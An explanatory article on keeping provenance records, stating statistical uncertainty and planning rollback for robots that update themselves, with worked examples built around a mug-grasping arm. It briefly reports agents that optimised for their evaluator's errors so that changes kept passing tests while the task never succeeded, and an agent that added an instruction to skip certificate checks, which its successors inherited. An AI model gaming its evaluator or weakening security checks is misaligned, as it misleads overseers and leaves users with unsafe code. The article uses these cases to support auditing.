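# Provenance, uncertainty and rollback for robots that modify themselves

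## How a deployed robot changes itself, and what is asked of each change

A self-modifying embodied agent is a robot, or a software agent acting through a body, that makes lasting changes to its own behaviour or learning after deployment. Most robots don't do this. According to *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (Nguyen, Raha and colleagues, 2026), engineers usually train a humanoid robot's controller offline for a fixed objective, freeze it, and leave it in service for months or years while the robot's tasks, surroundings and body drift away from the training data. A robot that updates itself can adapt to that drift, but whoever is responsible for it must then keep track of how it differs from the version that was tested and approved. They need to know where each change came from (provenance) and how far the evidence supports it (uncertainty), and they need to be able to return to an earlier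 stored version (rollback).

### One missed grasp and the places to store a fix

A robot arm that clears tables might repeatedly fail to grasp mugs, with the gripper closing beside the handle or catching the rim and slipping. In *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026) discuss an arm with a similar problem and observe that a single symptom can have several causes, each requiring a change to a different part of the system.

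The arm's policy is the learned controller that turns camera images, joint angles and force readings into motor commands. If the policy never produces the small sideways motion that would correct a near miss, a person can take over and demonstrate the motion, and further training can work it into the policy's weights. The fault may instead be in the world model, a learned predictor of what follows an action, which many robots carry. If that model predicts a firm hold from a light touch, refitting it to recorded contacts corrects the prediction. Or the arm may have recovered from this slip before without saving the recovery. The fix is then to add a skill, such as a short program that releases, backs off and grasps again, to a skill library from which later tasks can call it.

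A memory note is a smaller change than any of these. *Governable Individuals* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) gives the harmless example "the glass shelf flexes, grip lower", but warns that a robot which later condenses its notes into general rules could turn this one into permission to override its grip limits whenever it is uncertain. The problem may also be in the robot's body. Nguyen and colleagues include calibration and the condition of sensors and motors among the things a self-evolving robot keeps up to date. A camera that has shifted on its bracket needs a new calibration value, which requires no learning. Finally, the arm may spend its practice on grasps it already makes well. That is a fault in the training procedure, which is the set of rules for choosing which attempts to collect, how to score them and how to turn them into a new version.

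Each such lasting change is an update. The proposed new version is the candidate, and the version now in service is the incumbent.

| Where the fix is kept | The update for the mug grasp | What the update takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Policy weights | A recovery motion learned from a person's correction | The same camera views, command format and arm dynamics |
| World model | A better prediction of which touches become holds | A policy that stays near the contacts in the recorded data |
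| Skill library | A program that releases, backs off and regrasps | Its starting conditions, and a controller able to execute it |
| Memory note | Grip lower on the glass shelf | The shelf, and the policy whose behaviour prompted the note |
| Calibration value | A new offset between camera and gripper | A camera that has not moved since the measurement |
| Training procedure | A heavier penalty for slipping | A learner with the weakness that the penalty addresses |

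The right-hand column matters once a robot has made several changes in turn. Luo and colleagues point out that a new gripper can invalidate a stored force threshold while the release-and-regrasp strategy remains sound. They add that the same slip penalty can help one grasping policy and harm another, because the policies explore differently.

Many of the adjustments a robot makes are not updates. If its arm detects mid-reach that it will miss, corrects the wrist, and starts the next morning exactly as before, nothing has changed that anyone needs to record or undo. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, Han, Luo and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two by whether the change survives a declared reset. Nguyen and colleagues draw the same line by timescale. The robot acts with its components fixed in a fast loop of milliseconds to seconds, and updates take effect in a slow loop of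 hours to months.

Han and colleagues also separate a changed skill from a changed way of learning, with a pair of equations that reads, in slightly simplified notation:

xₜ₊₁ = U(xₜ, Dₜ; φₜ)

φₜ₊₁ = R(φₜ, xₜ, Dₜ)

Here x stands for what the robot has learned (its policy, models and skills), D for the experience it gathered in round t, and φ for the procedure that selects experience, scores it, and produces and accepts updates. U applies that procedure to produce the next version of the robot, and R revises the procedure itself. In ordinary robot learning, φ stays fixed. Han and colleagues call it recursive self-improvement when the system revises φ and then uses the revised version for later learning. For anyone who has to approve changes, the practical difference is that a bad grasping policy makes the robot drop mugs, while a bad scoring rule affects every policy it trains afterwards.

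### Three questions about one update

Suppose the arm has retrained overnight and a candidate policy is ready in the morning.

*Where did it come from?* A provenance record stores the answer, which should name the grasp attempts in the training data, the training code, the evaluator, and the person or rule that approved the result. The evaluator is whatever judged each attempt a success or a failure, and may be a sensor check, a program, a learned detector or a person. A version number cannot replace this record. Qin and colleagues argue that a name, a version tag or a hash of the weights identifies a fixed artefact, so after a month of learning in the field it refers to something that no longer exists.

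*How sure are we that it helps?* More practice is weak evidence that a change helps. Luo and colleagues cite work by Mirchandani and colleagues (2025) on five simulated and two real manipulation tasks. Adding the robots' own data brought modest gains that levelled off and, over two to four rounds of collection, sometimes reversed. Held-out trials, which are test attempts not used to train or choose the candidate, provide better evidence.

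*Can we get back?* Reloading the old weights is easy, but it may not undo all the effects of a change. *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Robo-COP, a system that tries out a candidate policy during normal work while a language model writes notes about what failed. If the candidate grasps badly, the memory fills with advice against using the learned policy for grasping. Restoring the old policy doesn't remove that advice, which would then steer the robot away from grasps the old policy makes well. Robo-COP therefore marks such notes as unverified after every adoption or reversal. Luo and colleagues conclude more generally that a rollback should restore a versioned bundle of components known to work together.

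Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. An update can be fully recorded yet harmful, and a team with an excellent backup still has to find out that it needs to restore it.

### What a body changes

Software agents that rewrite themselves raise the same questions, and can usually settle them with little effort. A coding agent edits a file, runs the tests, and discards the edit if they fail. Luo and colleagues compare this with a robot's situation and find that the physical setting changes the problem in several ways.

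Outcome checks are sometimes wrong, because no unit test can show whether a mug is securely held, and a program or person has to judge from sensor readings. FailBench, a benchmark from Luo and colleagues, tests success detectors on 2,197 real and simulated manipulation attempts. The best of 13 detectors based on vision-language models reached a balanced accuracy of 0.77, where guessing scores 0.5. If a detector scores a slipping grasp as a success, the slip enters the training data as an example to imitate, and the robot may repeat it in the next round. Careful design reduces these errors. In *ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026), the check for threading a zip tie uses two camera views to prevent false positives, and the check for inserting a pin combines visual alignment with the height of the arm's tip and an estimate of force.

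Every trial also takes robot time, wears the hardware, and often requires a person to put the mug back, which limits how much anyone can learn from testing. Zhang and colleagues gave each simulated task 50 held-out attempts and each real task 20, so the outcome of a single real attempt changes the success rate by five percentage points.

Grippers wear, calibration drifts, and people move things. These changes make old updates stale and comparisons spread over time less reliable. If the current version was tested on Monday and its proposed replacement on Friday, wear on the gripper pads may account for some of the difference in their results.

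Restoring last week's policy does not undo physical damage, such as a broken mug. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) includes harm to people who share the workspace among the irreversible outcomes, and concludes that the trial and error behind self-improvement takes few resources in software but becomes resource-intensive and risky on a robot.

The contrast is partly one of degree, since Luo and colleagues write only that digital snapshots are "often" restorable, and the tools and interfaces that software agents depend on also change. Still, a result from simulation can fail to hold on hardware. Xiao and colleagues had three coding agents try to get a robot to push a T-shaped block into a target position. All three succeeded in simulation, but two failed on the real robot. Xiao and colleagues attribute the failures to friction, robot dynamics and object motion that vary between trials and between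 machines.

### Harm during trials and harm after adoption

A self-modifying robot can do damage both while it looks for an improvement and after it adopts an update. During the search, the danger comes from exploring, collecting data, resetting the scene and trying out candidates. After the update, the robot may reach situations or issue commands that its existing safeguards do not cover. For example, an engineer may have validated the mug robot's force limit for a slow approach, but the new policy may approach fast.

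Luo and colleagues describe how failures in these periods can compound. The arm crushes an object while exploring. A revised reset routine then leaves the object where the gripper cannot reach it, and a detector that misses the damage records the whole episode as useful experience.

An adoption test, however strict, protects only the period after adoption, because the robot has to run the candidate to gather the evidence. More held-out trials make the operator surer of the candidate but also expose the mugs to it for longer, so protection during trials has to come from other measures. Xiao and colleagues confine the arm to a region large enough for the task. If the arm leaves that region, the attempt immediately ends as a failure and a reset follows. Zhang and colleagues keep the old policy available, so that it or a scripted motion can finish the job when the candidate fails at a skill.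 In their hardware tests, one candidate proved poor and Robo-COP rejected it. Over the 50 working trials on that task, the robot succeeded 44% of the time, against 46% for a version that never retrained. The difference is small, but the success rate measures only whether tasks were completed, not damage such as a chipped cup.

### Where the ideas come from

The oldest of these practices is to number software releases and keep earlier versions, so that a team can reinstall one when a new release causes problems. Control engineering contributed the fallback controller, a simpler, trusted controller that takes over when the main one looks unsafe. Qin and colleagues trace today's runtime safety envelopes to designs of this type, known as Simplex. Luo and colleagues describe a learning version from 2020, the Neural Simplex Architecture of Phan and colleagues. It switches to a baseline controller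 when the learned one issues a potentially unsafe command, retrains the learned one while the system runs, and then returns control to it. The case studies were a ground rover and an artificial pancreas. In reinforcement learning, Thomas and colleagues proposed high-confidence policy improvement in 2015. The user picks a performance floor and a confidence level, and the algorithm returns a new policy with a guarantee, at that confidence level, that its performance will exceed the floor. SPIBB, a 2019 method, keeps the baseline policy's behaviour wherever the data leave the estimate uncertain.

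Jürgen Schmidhuber set the strictest standard. The machine in *Gödel Machines* (2003) may change any part of its own program, but only after proving that the change is useful according to a utility function supplied by the user. The proof must also show that continuing to search for another rewrite would not be better, which is why Schmidhuber called each rewrite globally optimal. Because the proof comes before the change, the machine needs no trials and, in principle, no rollback.

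Such a proof needs axioms, built into the initial software, that describe the hardware, the software itself and, according to Schmidhuber's later survey *2006: Celebrating 75 years of AI* (2007), whatever is known about the environment. For the mug robot, those axioms would have to cover the friction of wet ceramic, the wear on the gripper pads and the habits of the people who leave mugs near table edges. Nobody can write them accurately, and a proof from inaccurate axioms gives little evidence of how the robot will behave in the kitchen. Tests sample its behaviour there directly, but they are few and fallible. Even the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that descends from this idea and modifies its own code, judges each new version with executable tests instead of proofs. Control engineers still prove narrower statements, for example that a robot's state will stay inside a certified safe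 set, but Luo and colleagues note that such guarantees hold only under assumptions about sensing, actuation and delay.

### Systems that modify themselves now

Robo-COP, which ran in simulation and on hardware, changes policy weights and memory notes. The policy sits inside a harness, the software that surrounds a model (prompts, tools, task routing and recovery rules), and a language model in that harness decides when the robot has enough new data to retrain. Over ten simulated tasks, held-out success averaged 73.8%, against 64.8% for the same harness with a frozen policy. However, the frozen version did better on the three tasks that the original policy could manage alone, at 89.3% to 80.0%. On three real tasks, average success rose from 38.3% to 50.0%, entirely because of one task, where success went from 7 of 20 attempts to 14 of 20 after one adopted update.

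*ASPIRE* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that adds to a skill library. A coding agent writes a robot program. When the program fails, the agent inspects a trace of each perception and motion call, repairs the program, and saves the repair as guidance for later tasks. Most of the results come from simulation. In the hardware tests, a two-armed robot programmed by a coding agent lifted a soda can in 19 of 20 attempts when the agent had the relevant skill from simulation, and in 13 of 20 without it. The agent still had to adapt its programs on the real machine. In a separate hardware experiment, the robot learned to solve a Rubik's Cube, with a person scrambling the cube and resetting the scene between episodes.

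In ENPIRE, coding agents rewrite the training code using the results of real trials. The main experiments ran on up to eight physical two-armed robot stations. Agents build the safety limits, reset routine and success check beforehand with human feedback, and the coding agents cannot change them afterwards. Xiao and colleagues report success rates of 99% on tasks such as sorting pins into a box, though each attempt allows eight retries.

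Other work uses no hardware. The household agent in *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) acts in a text environment. *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (2026) followed a simulated robot through 123 rounds in which agents rewrote its software and only people could alter the evaluators and tests. Luo and colleagues report that the changes kept passing their tests but the target task never succeeded, partly because the agent had optimised for the evaluator's errors.

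## Recording where each improvement came from

A robot can pass its tests round after round without ever completing its target task, as the simulated robot with 123 rounds of changes did. To find out why, its engineers need to know which evaluator passed each change and on which attempts, which they can know only if a person or program recorded it at the time.

Often nobody records where an improvement came from. *RoboLineage* (2026), which describes a record-keeping system tested on three kinds of real robot, argues that expert teams manage their data carefully but leave the reasons for their decisions scattered across scripts, local tools and people's memories. Months later, someone has to work out again which attempts justified a change to the training data, or which data produced a given policy.

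### What goes into the record

A provenance record starts with the parent, the version that the update modified. The parent is usually the incumbent, but an overnight training run may have started from last week's weights. In that case, a comparison with the incumbent reflects the effects of both this update and everything adopted since.

If a language model wrote the update or decided to start the training run, the record needs to include the model's exact version, the prompt it received and the memory notes it read. A false note can affect many updates, and engineers can find those updates only if each record lists the notes the model read.

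The next item in the record is the change itself. For a program or a note, this is the set of altered lines. For a retrained policy, it is the new weights file and the training code and settings that produced it. A hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, identifies the weights file.

The record needs to list each training episode, because "all grasps from September" refers to a different set of episodes once someone has deleted a corrupted file. RoboLineage writes this list, called a dataset lock, before training begins. The lock holds a hash for each stored item and the versions of the robot description, the task definition and the code that converts recordings for training. RoboLineage also keeps the attempts that the team excluded, with the reason.

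The evaluator's version should include its thresholds and, for a human judge, the written criteria. One record may list two evaluators, since one detector may have labelled the training attempts and another scored the held-out trials. The test results should give the outcome of each trial for both candidate and parent, because nobody can check a percentage alone or combine it with later trials. RoboLineage's evaluation summaries also list the task phase in which each failure happened, any safety problem, and anything the parent did better.

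A decision is of little use to the next engineer unless the reason is recorded with it. RoboLineage's release tickets show whether a candidate was held back because the data covered too little or because it failed at something its parent could do, two problems that call for different work. The record also names the person or rule that gave approval. When a person overrules the software, RoboLineage keeps both judgments and records who changed which field and on what evidence. In a test on 500 attempts, the software flagged 74 for inspection, and operators later changed 18.

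*SkillHone* (2026) covers software agents that revise their own skills. It records each step as a diagnosis, a proposed revision, the evidence and an outcome, which may be acceptance, rejection, a request for changes or deferral. Comparing two versions of a file shows only the revision. The other items let a later agent see what earlier agents tried, so it need not repeat the diagnosis.

A robot's record also needs an entry for the state of its hardware. *The Robot Data Factory* (2026) recommends recording the robot's body, sensors, control mode and safety limits with every episode, so that engineers can tell whether a failure came from the policy, the body or bad data.

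For the mug arm's overnight update, a full record might look like this. The values are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Update | grasp-14, new policy weights, 6 October, 04:10 |
| Diagnosis | Gripper closes on the rim and slips; the policy makes no sideways correction |
| Parent version | grasp-13, the incumbent |
| Generating model | The language model that picked the episodes and started the training run, with its exact version |
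| Prompt and memory | Prompt, stored in full; notes 31 ("rim grasps slip") and 37 ("left camera can't see the handle") |
| Difference | New weights, hash c40a…; training code revision 812; settings as for grasp-13 |
| Training episodes | Dataset lock 14: the 360 attempts behind grasp-13 and 60 new ones. Excluded: 7 with a blocked camera, 5 with disputed outcomes |
| Control | A person took over in 22 of the 60 new attempts; a label for every step |
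| Evaluator | Detector 4 labelled the older attempts and detector 5 the new ones; a person using criteria sheet 2 judged the held-out trials |
| Test results | 40 held-out trials each, alternating on 6 October: grasp-14 held the mug in 31, grasp-13 in 24; no breakages |
| Hardware and calibration | Arm 3; gripper pads fitted 28 September; camera calibration of 5 October; force limit 15 newtons |
| Decision | Adopt on arm 3 only; the other arms have older pads and need their own trials |
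| Approver | The shift engineer, by name, 6 October, 11:30, under adoption rule 3 |
| Version to return to | grasp-13, with the calibration and notes in use on 5 October |

RoboLineage notes that model cards and datasheets for datasets describe assumptions and intended uses, while experiment trackers organise training runs. A robot that retrains every week also needs a record of the decisions made between versions, linked to its physical attempts. RoboLineage has published templates for recording these decisions in files that software can check automatically. The templates are still one group's proposal, tried on tabletop tasks with three pairings of robot and learning method.

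### Lineage as a directed graph

Records become more useful once software links them. In a directed graph, each item is a node, and an arrow leads from an item to whatever someone produced with its help. RoboLineage's nodes include robot descriptions, attempts, reviews, dataset locks, policies, evaluations and release tickets. Its arrows have types, such as "reviews", "admits", "trains" and "evaluates". A small piece of the mug arm's graph looks like this:

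episode 412 → label 412 → dataset lock 14 → grasp-14

detector 5 → label 412

Now suppose the engineers learn that detector 5 counts a slow slip as a hold. Every policy they can reach from detector 5 by following arrows is suspect. If a database keeps the nodes in one table and the arrows in another, a single query finds them:

```
WITH RECURSIVE reached(id) AS (
  SELECT 'detector-5'
  UNION
  SELECT edge.target
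  FROM edge JOIN reached ON edge.source = reached.id
)
SELECT node.id
FROM node JOIN reached ON node.id = reached.id
WHERE node.kind = 'policy';
```

The query starts at the detector, adds everything one arrow away, and repeats until it finds nothing new. The last line keeps only the policies. Replacing "detector-5" with "episode-412" finds every policy version that descends from that attempt. Tracing an evaluator this way works only if it has its own node, because the query doesn't search free-text comments.

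Arrows also have to run from each policy to the data collected while it was in use. Recordings of grasp-14 in service may be used to train grasp-15, so a fault in grasp-14 can pass to grasp-15 through the recordings even if nobody reuses the weights. RoboLineage therefore records which policy was controlling the robot when it collected each batch.

An attempt can influence a later policy without entering the training set. One trace in RoboLineage's public release begins with a failed grasp with the gripper off centre. The software keeps the attempt out of training and labels it a useful failure. A report on the dataset then lists a gap in the grasp locations, and the operator receives a request to collect successful grasps from neglected parts of the table. If the original label had been wrong, the next dataset would be skewed towards fixing a problem that didn't exist, and a search limited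 to training data would miss the connection.

Faults can persist through many steps of such chains. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on software agents. Some benchmark tasks used self-signed security certificates, which led one agent to add a standing instruction to skip certificate checks. Its successors inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on harmless tasks, even after further rounds on a clean benchmark. An engineer who looked only at the latest benchmark would see nothing wrong, but tracing forward from the contaminated benchmark would identify all of these successors.

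The search returns a list of versions that may have caused a fault. One mislabelled grasp among 420 may have made no difference to grasp-14, so finding the version that caused the fault takes further tests.

Some evidence suggests that linked records help with later training as well as audits. In RoboLineage's experiments with real robots, software chose what data to collect over three rounds. When it could consult the history of earlier rounds, final success averaged 83.3% at stacking cubes and 78.9% at opening a drawer. When it saw only the current round, the figures were 70.0% and 66.7%. Human experts achieved 86.7% and 81.1%. Each figure averages three runs with 60 final trials per run. The experiment measured the value of remembering earlier rounds, but RoboLineage did not separately test whether dataset locks or release tickets improve anything.

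### Who was in control

A person took over in 22 of the mug arm's 60 new attempts. If the record holds only "mug lifted, success" for each of these, the arm will learn from its own bad approach and the person's rescue as if they were parts of one good grasp.

*TORL-VLA* (2026) studies this problem on a real arm with touch sensors in its fingertips. The arm puts a coffee cup into a tight holder, closes a latch and moves an egg. A large, frozen pretrained policy proposes the next half-second of movement. A small network adjusts the proposal around the difficult contacts and keeps learning while the robot works. People step in when the arm is stuck, about to fail or pressing dangerously.

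The small network learns with the help of a critic, a learned estimate of how much reward will follow an action. The reward is sparse: a person judges whether each subtask succeeded. Simplified slightly, an ordinary critic learns to predict this target for each half-second chunk:

y = R + γᴷ Q(next)

R is the reward received during the chunk, and Q(next) is the critic's estimate of what will follow. K is the number of control steps in the chunk, here 10, and γ is a discount of 0.99 per step. When the episode ends, the second term is zero.

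Suppose the robot jams the cup against the rim and a person takes over and will probably finish the job, so Q(next) is 0.9. The target for the jam is 0 + 0.904 × 0.9, or about 0.81, so the critic learns that jamming the cup is nearly as good as placing it.

To prevent this, TORL-VLA stores a label with every control step that gives the source of the action as "policy" or "human". A marker m equals 1 when the policy mostly controlled one chunk and a person mostly controlled the next. Otherwise it is 0. A second, "intervention-censored" critic uses the marker in its target:

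y = R − c·m + (1 − m) γᴷ Q(next)

The penalty c for an intervention is 1. The target for the jammed cup becomes 0 − 1 + 0 = −1, however well the person finishes. The person's movements stay in the training data, and the network learns to imitate them. The network also keeps the ordinary critic, so it still learns which actions lead to completed tasks.

At the latch-locking stage, 125 of 162 training episodes contained at least one such takeover. The ordinary critic's average values differed only slightly between actions just before a takeover (0.247) and the robot's other actions (0.333). The censored critic's averages were −1.003 and 0.073. Much of that gap is expected, because the formula sets the target near −1 for actions just before a takeover and the comparison uses the training data.

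The robot's behaviour is better evidence. In the last 50 training episodes at this stage, 40% needed no human help, compared with 12% for a version without the censored critic. In the final tests, where any intervention counted as a failure, the full system completed the whole sequence in 28 of 30 attempts. Without the censored critic, the robot had two or three fewer successes out of 30 on each subtask, a difference small enough to be chance.

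The remedy needs a label for every step, since a single label for the whole episode doesn't show when the takeover happened. It also assumes that people take over because the robot is about to fail. If someone takes over the mug arm because they are in a hurry, the critic will penalise a sound grasp, so the record of each takeover should include the reason for it.

Many robots will need more than two labels. When Robo-COP's old policy or a scripted motion rescues a job, that success is not evidence for the candidate policy. The record should show which policy version, backup controller, script or person was in control during each period. RoboLineage logs operator stops and how data was collected, but leaves logging corrections made during deployment to future work.

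### Changes people can read and changes they cannot

Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* that a retrained skill "carries no changelog". An engineer can compare two versions of a program or a note line by line before release, but comparing two weights files shows only many changed numbers that mean nothing individually. Engineers have to run the skill many times and compare the results statistically. A model registry, which is a catalogue of trained models, doesn't solve this problem. According to Qin and colleagues, it gives each model an identity, a version and a release stage, but only records a promotion decision made elsewhere.

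A change to weights has to be explained from the surrounding record of episodes, training code, evaluator and tests. It also helps to keep other parts of the system fixed. In Qin and colleagues' simulated robot, the software that chooses between skills never changes, so any change in the robot's decisions must come from a skill module. TORL-VLA's frozen policy helps in a similar way, because everything the robot learns in service is stored in the small networks added to that policy.

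Skill libraries store a robot's changes as readable code, so each change can be described and tracked separately. *Playful Agentic Robot Learning* (Zhang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes RATs, a team of language-model agents that practises tasks of its own choosing in simulation before anyone assigns it one. When an attempt succeeds, RATs extracts reusable functions from the program, writes a description of each into the code, and adds them to the library as "experimental". It then tracks how reliably each function works. Functions that keep succeeding become "verified" and get priority when the planner looks for a skill. Those that keep failing become "deprecated", and RATs hides them from the planner.

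An auditor has to know where a skill came from, even though that isn't needed to choose one. In RATs, some functions come from successful programs, while others are helpers that an agent drafted after repeated failures. By default, another agent merges or rewrites near-duplicates every five rounds. A merged function has at least two parents, so a record with room for only one loses part of its history. The record should also give the versions of the agents that judged the attempts, because the "verified" status depends on them.

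*Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a fuller header for the skill files of software agents. The header includes the version, the parent version, the traces that prompted the change and the evaluation status. Rejected candidates stay in the lineage graph as inactive branches, where a later agent can see that someone already tried the idea.

A change can be easy to read and still be bad. Anyone can understand a line that sets the grip force to 8 newtons, but they can't tell from it whether 8 newtons will hold a wet mug. *From Interaction Traces to Persistent Skills* (2026) tested versioned skills with provenance records on agents that operate desktop programs. In the image editor GIMP, agents could revise a skill repeatedly, with every edit accepted, and still fail the task that had prompted the revisions. The agents also consulted skills on tasks other than those the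 skills came from. The record of an intended fix therefore needs a later entry on whether it worked, and the lineage graph needs arrows for each use of a skill as well as for its origin.

### A log from which the agent can be rebuilt

Most systems write their records alongside the work, but *The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) proposes treating the log as the agent's primary state. Its software, ActiveGraph, adds every rule change, model call, tool call and result to a single append-only log. Each event has an identifier, a type, its content, a time, the actor that produced it and a pointer to the event that caused it, if there is one. ActiveGraph reconstructs the agent's current state by replaying the log from the beginning, a technique called event sourcing.

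Replaying a log is harder when the agent uses a language model, since the model may answer the same prompt differently each time. ActiveGraph stores each answer under a hash of the complete request and returns the stored answer during a replay. In strict mode it also runs the agent's code again, compares the new events with the old ones, and raises an error at the first difference.

An engineer can also fork a run. ActiveGraph copies the events up to a chosen point, and the agent continues from there after the engineer makes a change. If the change comes at step 150 of a 200-step run, the earlier steps need no new model calls. The software then lists how the two runs differ.

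Nakajima's main example is an agent that researches three companies for an investor. The run has 671 events, including 103 model calls and 48 tool calls, all of which used prerecorded answers. The run demonstrates the mechanism but does not measure task performance, and Nakajima discusses self-improving agents only as a possible use.

For the mug arm, a replay could reconstruct which notes the language model had read when it started the training run. A fork could test whether the model would have picked different episodes without note 31. But a fork couldn't show whether the mug would then have stayed in the gripper, because testing that requires new physical attempts or a simulator. Nakajima acknowledges a related limit, that a tool that changes the outside world does so on the first run, and replaying the log reproduces only the record of what happened.

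Log size is another obstacle, because ActiveGraph cannot yet compress old history and so replays even a million-event run in full. A robot that logged 20 motor commands a second, the rate at which TORL-VLA runs, would pass a million events in about 14 hours. A robot's log should therefore hold decisions and updates, with hashes that point to sensor recordings stored elsewhere.

### What records cost and how they go wrong

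The structured records take up almost no space. In RoboLineage, they added 68 KiB per attempt to raw recordings that averaged 72.6 MiB, an increase of 0.09%. A thousand attempts would produce about 71 GiB of recordings and 66 MiB of records, so storage needs depend mainly on how long a team keeps the video. If the team deletes it, the hashes still identify what the evaluator saw, but nobody can review the footage and reach a different judgment.

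Good software can reduce the labour. Two trained operators used both RoboLineage and a lab's usual scripts and review sheets in 12 matched sessions of 30 attempts. Work other than running the robot took 89.7 minutes per session with the scripts and sheets, and 13.7 with RoboLineage. These figures leave out the initial set-up for each robot, and each session also cost about $11.60 in calls to outside models.

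Recordings made in homes raise a privacy problem that RoboLineage's laboratory tasks did not, because a kitchen camera also picks up faces, letters and medicine bottles. Pu and colleagues, writing about self-improving AI in general, warn that stored interactions can expose private information and that later versions may inherit it. If a resident asks the operator to delete a recording, the lineage query finds every policy trained on it. Deleting the video doesn't change those policies, so the operator still has to decide whether to retrain without it. The record can keep the episode's number and the reason the video is missing.

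RoboLineage's public release offers a partial solution. Outsiders can recompute its published scores from labels, selected frames and hashes, without the private full-resolution videos, although they can't recheck every judgment. In a home, even a selected frame may show someone's face, and sending frames to an outside company's model also discloses them. When RoboLineage's reviews ran on a local model, 82.5% of 200 attempts were judged correctly and 53 of the 200 were referred to a person. The full system with a hosted model reached 96% accuracy on the complete set of 500 attempts.

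Records can also be complete but wrong. Experts would have excluded 194 of those 500 attempts from the training data. RoboLineage's software admitted four of these (2.1%), while a vision-language model that judged the videos directly, without RoboLineage's structured review, admitted 16%. An attempt admitted by mistake can still have a full set of files and matching hashes. Signatures don't reveal the mistake because they only show whether anyone altered the record later.

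Descriptions of the system can also be wrong. Qin and colleagues found that their own documentation described four skill modules as phases of a task. Each module had actually learned the whole task, and a clock switched between them. Anyone who traced a fault to one of these modules would have started with a wrong idea of what it did.

A team can find such errors by comparing the records with what they describe. To check labels, a second person can judge a random sample of attempts from the raw video without seeing the first verdict. The team can then store the rate of disagreement next to the evaluator's version. The team has to do this check before it deletes the video.

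## Stating how sure one is that an update helps

Suppose the arm's incumbent policy holds the mug in 74 of 100 held-out trials and a candidate holds it in 82 of 100. The candidate looks 8 points better, but both counts would probably change if someone ran the trials again. A confidence interval gives a range for the true difference. Yu (2026), in *You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop*, describes AgenticRobotics, software in which a language model manages the training and testing of robot policies. It calculates the margin with the Agresti–Caffo formula, which adds one success and one failure to each policy's results:

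p̃ = (k + 1)/(n + 2)

w = 1.96 √[ p̃₀(1 − p̃₀)/(n₀ + 2) + p̃₁(1 − p̃₁)/(n₁ + 2) ]

Here k is the number of successes in n trials, 0 marks the incumbent, 1 marks the candidate, and the factor 1.96 sets the confidence level at 95%. The adjusted rates are 75/102 = 0.735 and 83/102 = 0.814. The two terms under the root are 0.00191 and 0.00149, so w = 1.96 × 0.0583 = 0.114, or 11.4 points. The interval is centred on the difference between the adjusted rates, 7.8 points, so it runs from −3.6 to +19.3 points. The candidate could therefore still be slightly worse than the incumbent. If the success rates stayed the same, the interval would exclude zero after about 210 trials of each policy.

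An engineer may prefer to calculate the probability that the candidate is better. This can be done with Bayesian methods, which combine the trial results with a prior (what one believed before the trials) to give a posterior probability. If the prior treats every success rate between 0 and 100% as equally likely, the posterior for the true success rate is a Beta(75, 27) distribution for the incumbent and Beta(83, 19) for the candidate. The probability is then about 91% that the candidate's rate is higher, about 69% that it is more than 5 points higher, and about 1% that it is more than 5 points lower.

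A 91% probability that the candidate is better is consistent with a 95% interval that includes zero, because the interval excludes zero only when the probability reaches roughly 97.5%. The probability also depends on the prior. If past overnight updates rarely moved the success rate by more than a few points, a fairer prior for the difference might be a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 4 points. With that prior, the probability falls to about 78% and the expected gain to 2.5 points. Anyone who quotes a posterior should therefore give the prior too.

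### Testing both policies from the same starts

Some mug positions are harder than others, and one policy may get more of the hard ones by chance. Paired trials reduce this problem by having both policies try to grasp the mug at each position. When both succeed or both fail, the pair doesn't show which policy is better, so the comparison depends on the pairs whose outcomes differ.

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses an exact test of this kind for self-improving software. If two versions are equally good, each is equally likely to win any pair in which their results differ. The test calculates the probability that the candidate would then win at least as many of these pairs as it did.

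The same totals of 82 and 74 can then be strong or weak evidence that the update helps. If the candidate won eight pairs and lost none, a fair coin would do as well with probability 1/2⁸, or 0.4%. If it won 21 and lost 13, the difference is still eight, but the probability is 11.5%. Nobody can tell these cases apart from a record that holds only the two totals.

Starting trials from the same conditions doesn't guarantee the same outcome. When Yu reran one policy on 100 simulated episodes with the same weights and random seed, 22 outcomes flipped. Pairing trials is still valuable because both policies face the same conditions. In Yu's statistical simulations, tests designed for repeated checking wrongly favoured a useless candidate about 0.3% of the time when random shifts in difficulty affected both policies equally, and between 11.8% and 50.5% of the time when the shifts affected each policy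 separately. On a real arm, gripper wear between one policy's trials and the other's could cause such separate shifts.

### Showing that an old skill is intact

An update that makes a robot arm better at grasping mugs may make it worse at stacking plates. Ma and Wu (2026), in *When Validation Stops Learning*, calculate how many paired trials it takes to show that an old skill has not fallen by more than 5 points. Their example has three comparisons, which could be one each for mugs, plates and bowls.

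They start with an error budget. Suppose a robot tests a new candidate every night, and each test has a 5% chance of passing a useless one. After 20 useless candidates, the chance that at least one has passed is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. To keep the chance of any such error below a total δ, however long the robot runs, Ma and Wu give attempt number t the share

αₜ = 6δ/(π²t²)

Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, these shares add up to δ. With δ = 5%, the first attempt gets 3.04%, the second 0.76% and the tenth 0.03%.

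Now score each pair as X = 1 if only the candidate succeeds, −1 if only the old version succeeds, and 0 if their outcomes match. Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound for averages, uses only the fact that X lies between −1 and 1. It limits the chance that the average of n pairs misses the true difference by r or more, in a given direction, to exp(−nr²/2). Three comparisons with two directions each make six possible errors, which have to fit within the first attempt's share:

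6 exp(−nr²/2) ≤ 0.0304

Suppose the outcomes match in every pair, so that the observed difference is zero. The true success rate could still have fallen by up to r. To rule out a fall of more than 5 points, r must be at most 0.05:

n ≥ 2 ln(6/0.0304)/0.05² ≈ 4,228.2

This rounds up to 4,229 pairs per comparison. With two policies and three comparisons, the arm would have to make 25,374 attempts. At one attempt a minute, it would have to run continuously for nearly 18 days.

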